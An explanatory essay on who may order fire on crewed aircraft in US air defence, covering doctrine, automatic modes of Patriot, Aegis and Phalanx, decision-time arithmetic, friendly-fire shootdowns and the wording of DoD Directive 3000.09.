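# Human authority over decisions to fire on crewed aircraft, and the rules for automated air defence

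## Who decides whether to fire on an aircraft?

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft and missiles in flight and destroying them before they reach their targets. Armies do this with ground batteries, navies with warships and air forces with fighters, and computers have long done much of the work. Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, entered service in 1984 with a mode in which it fires without waiting for its crew, although the Army at first told crews to leave that mode off. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recounts this history in *Patriot Wars*.

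An air defence battery may track fighters carrying one or two people, airliners that may carry hundreds, and cruise missiles carrying nobody. Armed forces decide in advance who may order fire on a crewed aircraft (one with people on board, military or civilian) and how much of the decision a machine may make. The United States publishes much of its arrangement. The main text is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), doctrine that binds all the American services. A new edition replaced it in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, which lists a one-word change to the definition of combat identification among the differences.

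### From radar echo to launch

Suppose a battery's radar picks up an object 80 kilometres away, flying straight towards it at 250 metres a second, about the speed of an airliner. The object will be overhead in a little over five minutes.

The radar detects objects, but people decide beforehand where to put it and which way to face it. A single echo means little, so software or an operator must next judge that a series of echoes comes from one object. This produces a track, the system's running record of that object's position, speed, height and (later) identity. A track can also appear when there is no real object. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists "ghosting", the appearance of fictitious targets on Patriot screens, among the system's known problems.

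The next step is to classify the object being tracked. Software compares its speed, height and path with stored data on aircraft, ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's own emissions. Operators add information the radar cannot supply, for instance that a friendly strike force is due back along that bearing.

Identifying whose object it is takes more judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish positive from procedural methods. Positive identification relies on evidence about the object itself: a sighting, its known place of take-off, its radar signature or a reply from its transponder. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. Planners set corridors, heights and times for friendly flights. An aircraft that keeps to them counts as friendly, and one that breaks them may count as hostile if nobody can identify it otherwise. A damaged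 friendly aircraft can also break them by taking the shortest way home. Crews may also extend one track's identity to others flying in formation with it, which the Joint Chiefs describe as "guilt by association".

The transponder method is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. The battery sends a coded radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but IFF cannot identify enemies. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy because the transponder may have failed, the crew may have loaded the wrong code or switched the set off, an ally's equipment may not match, and civilian aircraft do not carry the secure military codes. American planners are supposed to allow for this by setting where crews turn their transponders on and off, and how aircraft that cannot identify themselves should return.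 Bertuccelli notes that a Patriot crew that gets no reply can call up the track's flight history or ask other sources, such as AWACS radar aircraft, if those are working.

Software can also do all of the identification. Patriot has an automatic identification function, and so does Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the function saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but it can also lead to fire on friendly or civilian aircraft, or to an enemy aircraft being labelled friendly and left alone.

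Next, someone must pair the track with a weapon. A computer works out which launcher can reach the object and when. A higher headquarters may make the choice itself, or leave it to the battery and step in to prevent two batteries from firing at the same target. According to Bertuccelli, one officer in a Patriot crew judges the object's identity and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with the track and fires the missile.

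Bertuccelli also used open sources to estimate how long each step takes: 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for the officer to verify the track and its identity, and 20 to select a launcher and load the missile's data. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, in which the object in the example would fly between 12 and 25 kilometres. The crew would still have minutes left. A short-range ballistic missile would leave them much less time. Iraq's Al Samoud flew for three to four minutes in all, by his figures, so the same steps would take between a fifth and more than half of its flight.

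After launch, the operator can abort the missile in flight. The crew then has to assess the result, and does so before firing again if there is time. The screen can show that a track has ended, but not who was in the aircraft. Bertuccelli listed the lack of immediate feedback as one of the weaknesses of the Patriot display.

### Who holds the authority to fire

The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three powers. Identification authority is the power to label a track hostile. Commit authority lets a headquarters send a fighter to intercept the object or tell a battery to track and target it, but does not include permission to shoot. Ordering fire requires engagement authority. One unit may hold all three powers, but the decision to engage is still separate.

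Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation and normally passes this authority to an area air defence commander. That commander may pass it on to regional or sector commanders, and from there it can go to a battalion's fire direction centre or a single battery. At sea it can go to a ship, and American cruisers and destroyers carry the equipment to run a region or sector themselves. Under a recent U.S. Air Force advisory, *Point Defense of Air Bases*, an air base commander may also use the base's own weapons against small drones and other new threats, if higher authority has delegated that power.

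The level of command that can authorise fire depends on the target. The 2017 doctrine gives short-range units authority over cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries authority over ballistic missiles, but normally reserves authority over enemy aircraft for the sector commander or someone higher. American air forces generally delegate more than this. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) treats decentralised execution, with responsibility at the lowest possible level, as a fundamental tenet. The Joint Chiefs accept a slower decision for aircraft on the grounds that a senior commander is better placed to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft and that a junior one might escalate a conflict by mistake. They do not mention passengers in either reason, and because the rule applies only "normally", a commander can make other arrangements.

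The doctrine also describes how a headquarters supervises its batteries. Under centralised control, the usual arrangement for aircraft, a battery must ask its headquarters for permission to fire on each track. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the battery and intervenes only when needed. In this doctrine, "autonomous operations" means that a battery has lost all contact with its headquarters, and its human commander takes full responsibility under the last orders received.

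Those orders include the rules of engagement, a force's directions on when, against whom and on whose authority it may fire. They reflect policy as well as law, so they can be stricter than the law requires. For example, they might forbid firing at an aircraft that nobody has seen with their own eyes. The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a manual for American military lawyers, explains the standing US rules, which date from 2005 and are partly secret. Just Security, a website on law and national security, also dates their latest revision to 2005.

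A shorter order, the weapons control status, tells a unit how freely it may fire within those rules:

- **Free:** it may fire on anything that it has not identified as friendly.
- **Tight:** it may fire only on what it has identified as hostile.
- **Hold:** it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

The object in the example has given no IFF reply and follows no corridor. A unit on "free" may fire on it, but a unit on "tight" may not unless the object has been labelled hostile. On "tight", the decision therefore depends on the person or system that assigns the label.

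Self-defence cuts across the whole structure. Under the American rules a unit commander always keeps the right, and indeed the obligation, to defend the unit and other US forces nearby against a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. The Operational Law Handbook defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, including force that impedes the unit's mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Officers at any level may judge what is imminent from the facts known to them at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. A missile diving on a battery is already an attack. An approaching aircraft is usually no more than evidence of what its pilot may mean to do, and the officer has to infer the pilot's purpose from course, height, speed and silence on the radio. No such inference is necessary once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, since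 units may then fire on its members for what they are. (A declared hostile force is an organisation. A "hostile" track is one object with a label, and the label may be wrong.)

In practice, commanders have restricted even self-defence. Hawley reports that after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. He does not explain how this fitted with the right of self-defence that commanders are supposed always to keep. He says the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, although no more missiles came after the order.

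### Consent, veto and absence

Whoever holds the authority to fire, someone must decide in advance what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. In a semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a target and fires only if a person consents. In an automatic mode, it fires on targets that meet set criteria unless a person stops it. Bertuccelli uses the engineering terms "management by consent" for the first mode and "management by exception" for the second. Soldiers and engineers also say the human is "in the loop" when consent is required and "on the loop" when the human can only intervene.

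The same crew at the same console can work under either arrangement, but the effect of hesitation differs. If a launch needs the operator's consent, hesitating lets the aircraft fly on, and perhaps lets an attacker through, whereas if the operator has only a veto, the missile launches unless the operator stops it in time. Consent and veto can also apply at different levels of command. A battery may need its own officer's consent for every launch while the headquarters above it, under decentralised control, can only veto the officer's decisions.

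In the third arrangement, no one can intervene once the system is running. People still shape the result, but only through earlier decisions, when they write the criteria, choose the place and switch the system on. Safeguard, an American system for defence against nuclear missiles, operated briefly in the 1970s and came close to this arrangement. According to Hawley, people would give the signal to begin and the computer would run the battle at the edge of space, where there were unlikely to be any airliners.

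The distinction between a human veto and no human control is less firm than the definitions suggest. A crew that cannot follow what the system is doing, or has never learned when to doubt it, will not use its veto in time. After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The system's mode setting is therefore not a reliable measure of how much control the crew has.

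### What people on board change

A wrong shot at a drone or a false missile track usually wastes an interceptor. Debris may fall on people below, or the interceptor may hit something else, but usually nobody dies. A wrong shot at a crewed aircraft kills friendly aircrew or passengers. Holding fire can also lead to deaths. Bertuccelli estimated that a missile let through might kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten.

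On those numbers, a crew should fire on very slight suspicion. Let *p* be the probability that the track is a real threat, *M* the deaths if a real threat gets through, and *W* the deaths if the shot is a mistake. If only deaths count and a shot always hits, firing saves lives on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. With *M* at 1,000 and *W* at 10, *p* need only exceed about 1 per cent. But Bertuccelli had in mind a missile carrying a weapon of mass destruction as the real threat, and a warplane as the aircraft shot down by mistake. If the aircraft carries 200 passengers and the feared attack threatens 20 people on the ground, *p* must exceed about 91 per cent. The confidence needed depends on the target, which is one argument for leaving the judgement with someone who can ask what the target might be.

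A crewed aircraft can also answer. Its pilot may hear a radio warning and turn away, or a fighter may go up and look. The American rules tell forces to try to calm a situation first if time and circumstances allow, though they do not insist on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that civilian aircraft, even an adversary's, may go on using an international air corridor until the proper authority closes it, and that air defence plans must be consistent with this. (What the law of armed conflict says about crews and passengers is a separate matter.)

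The higher authority, the request for permission and the radio warning apply only after a track has been classified as an aircraft, and classification is the step crews most readily leave to software. In March 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley writes that the battery could fire at such a missile in self-defence without asking permission. It fired, and both of the Tornado's crew died.

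## When do air defence systems fire on their own?

Armed forces let air defence systems fire on their own mostly against missiles, on the grounds that a person would decide too late. But this automation was first developed against crewed aircraft. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, traces the automation of American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, when Japanese pilots flew their aircraft into ships, and then to the fear of atomic attack from the air.

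### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement, which are easily confused. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual for the system describes automatic and manual modes of identification, and automatic and semi-automatic modes of engagement, which in principle allow four combinations. With automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, an officer must approve each shot, but software has already labelled the object hostile, and an officer in a hurry may have little else to go on. With manual identification and automatic engagement, the system fires on whatever a person has labelled hostile. That person therefore makes the judgement about identity, where a mistake is most likely to kill friendly aircrew or passengers.

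Hawley describes Patriot's automatic engagement mode as mostly all-or-nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence how the system chooses and engages targets. One of the contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a nuclear missile defence system designed to operate at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and ambiguous. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the logic was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

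Some in the Army had wanted automatic operation to be Patriot's normal mode. Despite the early order to leave it off, the automatic mode stayed in the system, partly because it was available from Safeguard and partly in case of a Cold War emergency. That emergency might have been a mass air attack, since in its 1987 manual the Army presents a battalion's 192 ready missiles as the firepower needed against large numbers of aircraft.

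The automatic mode came into use against ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the Gulf War of 1991 crews switched to automatic mode to fire on Iraqi Scuds. Hawley thinks intercepting ballistic missiles requires this mode because the steps are too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly. He also mentions anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft in that war, which he attributes to classification and identification errors in automatic mode.

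Crews can set a system to treat ballistic missiles and aircraft differently, at least in part. Hawley reports that Patriot batteries in 2003 were in a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", a name that implies a separate setting for such missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow a commander to order one weapons control status for ballistic missiles and another for "air-breathing" threats. A battery can therefore be on "free" for ballistic missiles and on "tight", the normal status, for everything else.

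"Air-breathing" targets include cruise missiles as well as aircraft, because both have engines that draw in air, so this division does not exactly separate crewed targets from uncrewed ones. It also protects aircraft only as long as the software classifies tracks correctly. The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 began with a false ballistic missile track.

Less public information is available about Aegis. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of naval combat systems, calls for these manuals to describe what a system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, in air defence and other missions. The manuals should also help in writing "ship doctrine", meaning roughly a ship's own standing rules for using the system. So automatic operation against air targets is an ordinary setting on American warships, though the specification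 does not show how often Aegis crews choose it. An anonymous online catalogue, Artificial Weapons' *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, calls the fully automatic mode "Auto Special" and describes it as a way to engage every detected threat without human authorisation when incoming weapons arrive too fast for a person to decide. The catalogue is weak evidence, and its claim that the mode engages every threat is hard to reconcile with doctrine that lets commanders treat aircraft and missiles differently.

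The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System links a ship's sensors to its short-range missiles, guns and decoys. It combines radar detections, intercepted radio emissions and IFF replies into tracks, then ranks the tracks by threat. It then either displays "recommend engage" to an operator or, in automatic mode, fires.

Phalanx is one of the weapons it can control, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. General Dynamics' brochure *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) advertises "completely autonomous" operation, from searching for a target to judging that the gun has destroyed it. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of firing at the maximum rate of 4,500 a minute.

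According to the U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, Phalanx was designed for use against anti-ship cruise missiles and fixed-wing aircraft at short range. General Dynamics also lists helicopters and "small terrorist aircraft" as targets. The gun has two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer program picks the target, opens fire and stops firing. In manual mode, the operator fires the gun and chooses when to do so, but the program still largely determines the target because it identifies the threat and recommends firing.

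There is too little public evidence about how crews set the modes of Tor and Pantsir, Russia's best-known short-range systems, to compare Russian practice with the American arrangement. As with the American systems, a target's distance and speed determine how long crews have to decide, and the shorter range of Tor and Pantsir leaves less time against a target at a given speed.

### What triggers automatic fire, and who decides

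The American services publish the kinds of evidence they use but not the thresholds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe an "ID matrix", a logic tree that sorts each track into a category such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The matrix can use IFF replies, position, height, heading and whether the track keeps to flight corridors. The Joint Chiefs give no speed or height above which a silent object becomes a target. The current procedures, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), have appendices that are held on the military's classified network.

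Suppose a warship's air defence system combines such criteria and fires on any object that returns no friendly IFF reply, flies below 100 metres at more than 200 metres a second, and is on course to pass within 2 kilometres of the ship. The speed condition excludes helicopters and light aircraft, the height condition excludes airliners at cruising altitude, and the course condition excludes traffic that will not come near the ship. But a friendly attack jet with a broken transponder, returning low and fast to an aircraft carrier that used this rule, would meet every condition.

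A higher speed threshold would protect the jet but might also let the missile through. If the threshold were 280 metres a second, the system would not fire on a jet flying at 250, or on a missile designed to fly just below 280. Speed distinguishes supersonic missiles from most aircraft quite well, but it is much less useful for telling a subsonic missile from a fast jet.

Several people shape the rules for automatic fire. Engineers write the logic, sometimes for a different weapon, as when Patriot used logic written for Safeguard. The area air defence commander develops the identification criteria for a campaign, and the joint force commander approves them together with the rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs include the parameters of automatic identification systems in that approval. A commander can revisit the criteria for engagement when the air raid warning rises from white (attack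 improbable) through yellow (probable) to red (imminent or under way), although the Joint Chiefs warn against tying a fixed action to a change of colour. An operator then has to turn the automatic mode on. When the system fires, the people who made most of the decisions may be hundreds of kilometres away or may have retired.

The Joint Chiefs' doctrine gives little guidance on when to use automatic fire. They observe that some surface-to-air systems can detect and engage automatically in "extremely dynamic" situations with many targets, but they set no threshold for using this capability. They are more definite about missiles, recommending that the rules of engagement normally allow a unit to fire as soon as it detects a cruise or ballistic missile, because of the missile's distinctive flight profile, its possible warhead and the speed of reaction required. They also recommend preplanned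 responses, especially against ballistic missiles. They make no equivalent recommendation of immediate fire for aircraft, and they tell units to use any time available to resolve doubts about a track before firing.

### How much time does the operator have?

The doctrine leans heavily on time, so it is worth working out how much there is. Suppose a radar first sees an object at distance *D*, and the defenders must hit it before it comes within distance *R*. At speed *v* the object takes (*D* − *R*) / *v* to cover the ground between. Part of that interval belongs to the machine, because the computer needs time to prepare the launch and the interceptor needs time to fly. If *f* stands for those two delays together, the operator has

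*T* = (*D* − *R*) / *v* − *f*

The object is assumed to fly straight in at a steady speed, and the radar to pick it up as soon as it can.

For a low object, *D* depends mainly on the curve of the Earth. From a height *h*, the line of sight touches the surface at a distance of about √(2*rh*), where *r* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by enlarging *r* by a third, to about 8,500 kilometres. With *h* in metres, the distance then comes to 4.12 × √*h* kilometres. The antenna and the target each have such a distance, and the two add up:

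radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

For an antenna 20 metres above the sea, a missile flying at 5 metres comes over the horizon at about 28 kilometres, and an aircraft at 50 metres does so at about 48 kilometres. The speeds, limits and delays in the table are illustrative.

| Target | Speed | Appears at | Must be hit by | Flight and reaction | Time for the operator | Share of each target if eight come at once |
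|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile at 5 m | 300 m/s | 28 km | 2 km | 20 s | 65 s | 8 s |
| Supersonic missile at 5 m | 850 m/s | 28 km | 2 km | 20 s | 10 s | 1 s |
| Aircraft at 50 m | 250 m/s | 48 km | 10 km | 30 s | 120 s | 15 s |

There is just enough time to run even the slowest of Bertuccelli's checks on a track (60 seconds) against one subsonic missile. There is time for only the quickest check (10 seconds) against the supersonic missile, and no time for any check if the radar takes ten seconds to turn its first echoes into a firm track. There is time for a slow check and a radio call when the target is a single low aircraft.

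Warning time for ballistic missiles has to be calculated separately, because they come down from far above the horizon and satellites may report the launch. The whole flight of Iraq's Al Hussein missile took six to seven minutes by Bertuccelli's figures, but a battery's own radar can track only part of the flight.

The formula gives the time available for consent. The time for a veto can be much shorter, because an automatic system may fire as soon as a track meets the criteria instead of waiting until the last possible moment. The Joint Chiefs favour engaging early so that there is time for a second shot. An operator who would have had two minutes to approve a shot might therefore have only a few seconds to stop it.

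An operator who can abort an interceptor in flight has some extra time to reverse the decision to fire, but gun shells cannot be recalled. The American order "cease engagement" stops further firing at a target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" also requires the crew to stop those missiles, if technically possible.

### Saturation

The last column of the table divides the operator's time by eight. If eight subsonic missiles cross the horizon together and one person deals with them in turn, each gets about 8 seconds, less than Bertuccelli's shortest check. The operator could clear six such missiles at 10 seconds a check, but only one at 60 seconds, so a saturation attack doesn't have to be very large. Several crews can share the work, but they must also avoid all firing at the same missile.

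Hawley would keep a high degree of automation despite everything he has seen go wrong with Patriot, because operators facing many incoming ballistic missiles could be overwhelmed if they insisted on approving each shot or supervised too closely. He treats both too little and too much trust in the machine as problems. The Joint Chiefs take a related view of command. They say a headquarters should keep the authority to fire for as long as it can manage the battle adequately, which implies that it should pass that authority down once it cannot keep up.

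Aircraft can also saturate a defence. If eight low-flying aircraft arrive at once, the operator has 15 seconds for each, enough for little more than a quick look at the screen. The Army had this kind of raid in mind in 1987 when it counted Patriot's missiles.

The shortage of time is also partly due to equipment. A radar in an aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon of about 400 kilometres for the same wave-skimming missile. If it could detect the missile at that distance, which is doubtful, the ship's operator would have over twenty minutes. The Joint Chiefs already describe methods of launching and guiding interceptors using another unit's sensors. An armed force that puts its only radar on a mast is therefore partly responsible for its lack of time, though a ship on its own may have no alternative.

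### Does the lack of time justify automatic fire?

The usual argument is that automatic fire is justified against missiles but seldom against aircraft, because missiles often arrive too fast for a person to decide whether to fire. In those cases, without automatic fire there would be no defence. Aircraft usually approach slowly enough to give a person minutes to decide.

Lack of time shows that a person cannot make the decision, but the case for automatic fire also requires that the machine make it well enough. That requirement is easier to meet with missiles, because a mistaken shot does little harm. A mistaken shot at a crewed aircraft does much more, so an air defence crew with ten seconds to judge an aircraft might still do better to hold fire than to let software decide. Even if some aircraft leave as little time as missiles do, it would not follow that a system should fire on them automatically.

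Most aircraft leave a crew time to decide. An airliner at 10,000 metres comes above the horizon of an antenna 20 metres up at about 430 kilometres, though the radar's power will usually set a shorter limit. Even an airliner first detected at 80 kilometres, flying at 250 metres a second, leaves over four minutes with the table's allowances for aircraft. Crews generally have the most time to decide about passengers at cruising height, who are the people most exposed to a wrongful shot.

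Low flight weakens this, but over open sea an aircraft at 50 metres still gave the operator two minutes. Hills make a bigger difference. If a ridge hides the same aircraft until it is 20 kilometres away, the operator has 40 seconds less 30, leaving 10 seconds, the same as for the supersonic missile. Planners can put a second radar on the ridge if their side holds the ridge.

Stand-off weapons, which an aircraft releases from a distance, raise a better objection. The Joint Chiefs want defenders to destroy the aircraft before it can release them. If it can release them at 40 kilometres, *R* is 40 rather than 10, and none of the two minutes is left. Automatic fire then seems to be the only way to destroy the aircraft in time.

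But automatic fire against aircraft helps only within a narrow band of weapon ranges. If flight and reaction take 30 seconds, which is generous at such distances, and the horizon is 48 kilometres away, a crew that needs 60 seconds to decide can stop an aircraft that must come within 25 kilometres to release its weapon. That distance rises to 38 kilometres for a crew that needs 10 seconds, and to 40 for a machine that needs no time. If the weapon has a longer reach, automatic fire does not help either, since the aircraft can release it before any interceptor arrives. The defenders then face a missile with nobody aboard, the target for which the case for automatic fire is strongest. They are worse off than if they had hit the aircraft, particularly if it carried several missiles, but they can still defend themselves.

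The strongest objection to ordering a system to fire automatically on missiles alone is that, in practice, it will fire on whatever it has classified as a missile. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, then in use as a tanker, as it came in to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. Whether a person or the system made that identification, it placed a jet with two people aboard in the category for which doctrine recommends immediate fire.

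Even a small error rate matters where friendly aircraft are common. As an invented example, suppose software mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, a thousand friendly flights pass a battery each day, and one enemy missile arrives each week. The system will then report about seven false missiles for every real one. If friendly flights were kept out of the area, nearly every report would be genuine. The safety of an automatic mode therefore depends heavily on what else is in the sky. A setting that is sensible during a missile attack in closed airspace can be reckless when the threat is low and friendly aircraft are flying.

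Mixed raids combine these difficulties. In the *Gettysburg* case, drones, missiles and returning jets were all in the air together. The Joint Chiefs accept that when aircraft and cruise missiles attack at the same time, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to rely on less certain identification and run a higher risk of hitting friendly aircraft in order to stop every attacker.

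One reply to this is that automating fire on missiles can give the operator more time to judge aircraft. Suppose the eight subsonic missiles in the table come over the horizon at the same moment as one unidentified low aircraft. An operator who handles the missiles needs the first 65 seconds for them and has 55 left for the aircraft. If the system handles the missiles, the operator has the full two minutes for the aircraft, which may have people aboard. This works only if the crew can automate fire on one class of target while keeping control of another, and only if the system does not misidentify the aircraft as a missile. If Hawley is right about the all-or-nothing mode, Patriot's original design fell short on the first condition.

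The argument from time supports automatic fire on missiles only where the system can reliably tell them from aircraft and commanders have cleared friendly and civilian traffic from the area. It gives little support to automatic fire on aircraft, even when time is just as short.

### Who gave the order on the *Yūgiri*?

Crews can also hit the wrong aircraft even when they have time to spare. On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was taking part in RIMPAC, a large naval exercise, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. An American A-6E Intruder, an attack aircraft with a crew of two, was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx guns to shoot at, but one of the guns hit the aircraft instead.

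The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reconstructs the event. The aircraft was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots (about 175 metres a second) under clear skies. The exercise tested how fast the ship could respond. The crew were to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and fire on the target. The gun, firing 50 rounds a second, set the jet's engines alight and knocked out its hydraulics. Both men ejected, and a boat from the *Yūgiri* picked them up within minutes. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Commander William Royster, later told his wife the two men were alive because the rounds had hit the middle of the aircraft rather than the cockpit.

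Japan's Defense Agency published its findings in October 1996. Its investigators concluded that the destroyer's gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the American aircraft to confirm its position, and they faulted the captain for failing to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The newspaper's earlier report, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), says that a Japanese navy official had suggested a mechanical problem and that the two navies stopped the ships from using live ammunition until they knew more.

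The two sides disagreed about the length of the tow cable, which determines how much too early the order came. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet. At 340 knots, it would have passed any given point about 23 seconds after the aircraft, a comfortable interval for an officer who is waiting for it. A Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which would have put the target about half a second behind the jet. If he was right, the margin was alarmingly small whoever gave the order.

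An officer ordered the gun to fire, so it did not open fire on its own, and the captain was there to catch the error. There was no attack, and the only time pressure came from the exercise's own test of speed. However, the officer's order did not determine which of two objects the gun would hit. This is now easier to check because Phalanx was later fitted with infrared and electro-optical cameras, aligned with the barrel, that let an operator see what it is pointing at.

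## Do national rules reserve the decision on crewed aircraft to a person?

The main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each shot at a crewed aircraft. The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), has since updated it. The directive sorts weapons by how much they do without an operator. Some must pass a review by senior officials before anyone may develop or field them.

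### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". Requiring an officer to press a button before each launch would presumably satisfy the phrase, but so might much less human involvement. A commander who expects only missiles that night, checks that the airspace is empty and switches on the automatic mode has used judgement about force without looking at any individual track. The system must also keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Its display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take.

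The department divides weapons by who selects the target:

- **Autonomous:** once someone activates it, the weapon can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous:** an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

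Patriot's automatic mode and its semi-automatic mode fit the last two definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets and choose when to fire, as long as the operator decides which of them to engage. If Patriot's software labels a track hostile and an officer approves the shot based on that label, the officer has selected the target under this definition.

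The glossary counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific target group, but not a type of aircraft. So an officer who orders fire on the four bombers approaching from the east has selected a target, but an officer who sets the system to fire on any bomber of that model has left the selection to the system.

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that the weapon and the plan for using it take account of risks to "non-targets", that the tests are realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.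 Friendly fighters and airliners are non-targets, so the reviewers ought to ask about them. However, they may accept better software or closed airspace as sufficient protection, without requiring a person to decide on each shot.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The department also accepts some mistaken fire in advance. Its definition of "failure" refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and excludes never firing as the way to minimise risk.

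### The exemption for air defence

Many air defence weapons do not need the senior review. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people, in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption covers the defence of staffed installations and of ships, vehicles and other platforms with people on board. Exempt weapons must still go through testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying equipment, and officials are supposed to record why the exemption applies.

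The people this clause mentions are the defenders. Anyone on board the target has to come in, if at all, through the word "materiel".

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode, firing on a missile approaching a destroyer, meets every condition of the local-defence exemption. Patriot is a harder case. The separate exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode, so Patriot cannot use it even when the crew has chosen to approve each shot. To be exempt, its automatic mode must qualify as local defence.

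Suppose a battery in that mode is protecting an air base from eight low-flying attack jets. An operator is supervising, the base is staffed, and eight aircraft at once could well count as a saturation attack. The exemption then applies only if a crewed jet counts as a materiel target, which the directive leaves to a dictionary definition.

If a battery crew had four minutes to decide whether to fire on a single unidentified aircraft 80 kilometres away, it would be hard to call the situation a time-critical attack, or an attack of any kind, although the glossary does not define the term. It would also be hard to describe a battery as local defence if it fired automatically on every silent aircraft in a corridor far from anything it was protecting.

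A weapon outside the exemption goes to senior review. The directive includes a flow chart of yes-or-no questions to guide officials, and none of the answers leads directly to a refusal. The department abandons the weapon only if the review does not end in approval. The combatant commanders, who run American operations, also need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exempt categories. An automatic weapon for shooting down crewed bombers hundreds of kilometres away would therefore need several signatures, but with those it could lawfully enter service under this policy.

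### From "humans" to "materiel"

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was more direct about people. It allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets in local defence "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Two paragraphs later, it required senior officials' approval for any weapon outside the listed uses. That included weapons that selected humans, so the exception did not ban them.

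| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets within the exemption | Any except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| What the weapon may defend | Installations and platforms with people, the platforms only from on board | The same, also by network from elsewhere, plus deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Reviewers must consider risks to non-targets | Not listed | Listed |
| Urgent waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception, but a separate rule requires a legal review |
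| Who supervises | A "human operator" | An "operator", defined as a person |

The new wording does not clearly change whether the exemption covers crewed aircraft. In 2012 the question was whether a system that selects an aircraft also selects its pilot, and since 2023 it has been whether an aircraft with a pilot in it is still only equipment. Someone who thought the old exemption covered crewed aircraft will probably think the new one does too. The answer determines only which officials must approve the weapon, so it matters less than the wording suggests.

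Changing "human operator" to "operator" matters even less, given the definition in the table. The wider geographic scope may matter more, because a supervised weapon can now qualify while defending a base from some distance away, which puts more of other people's air traffic within its reach.

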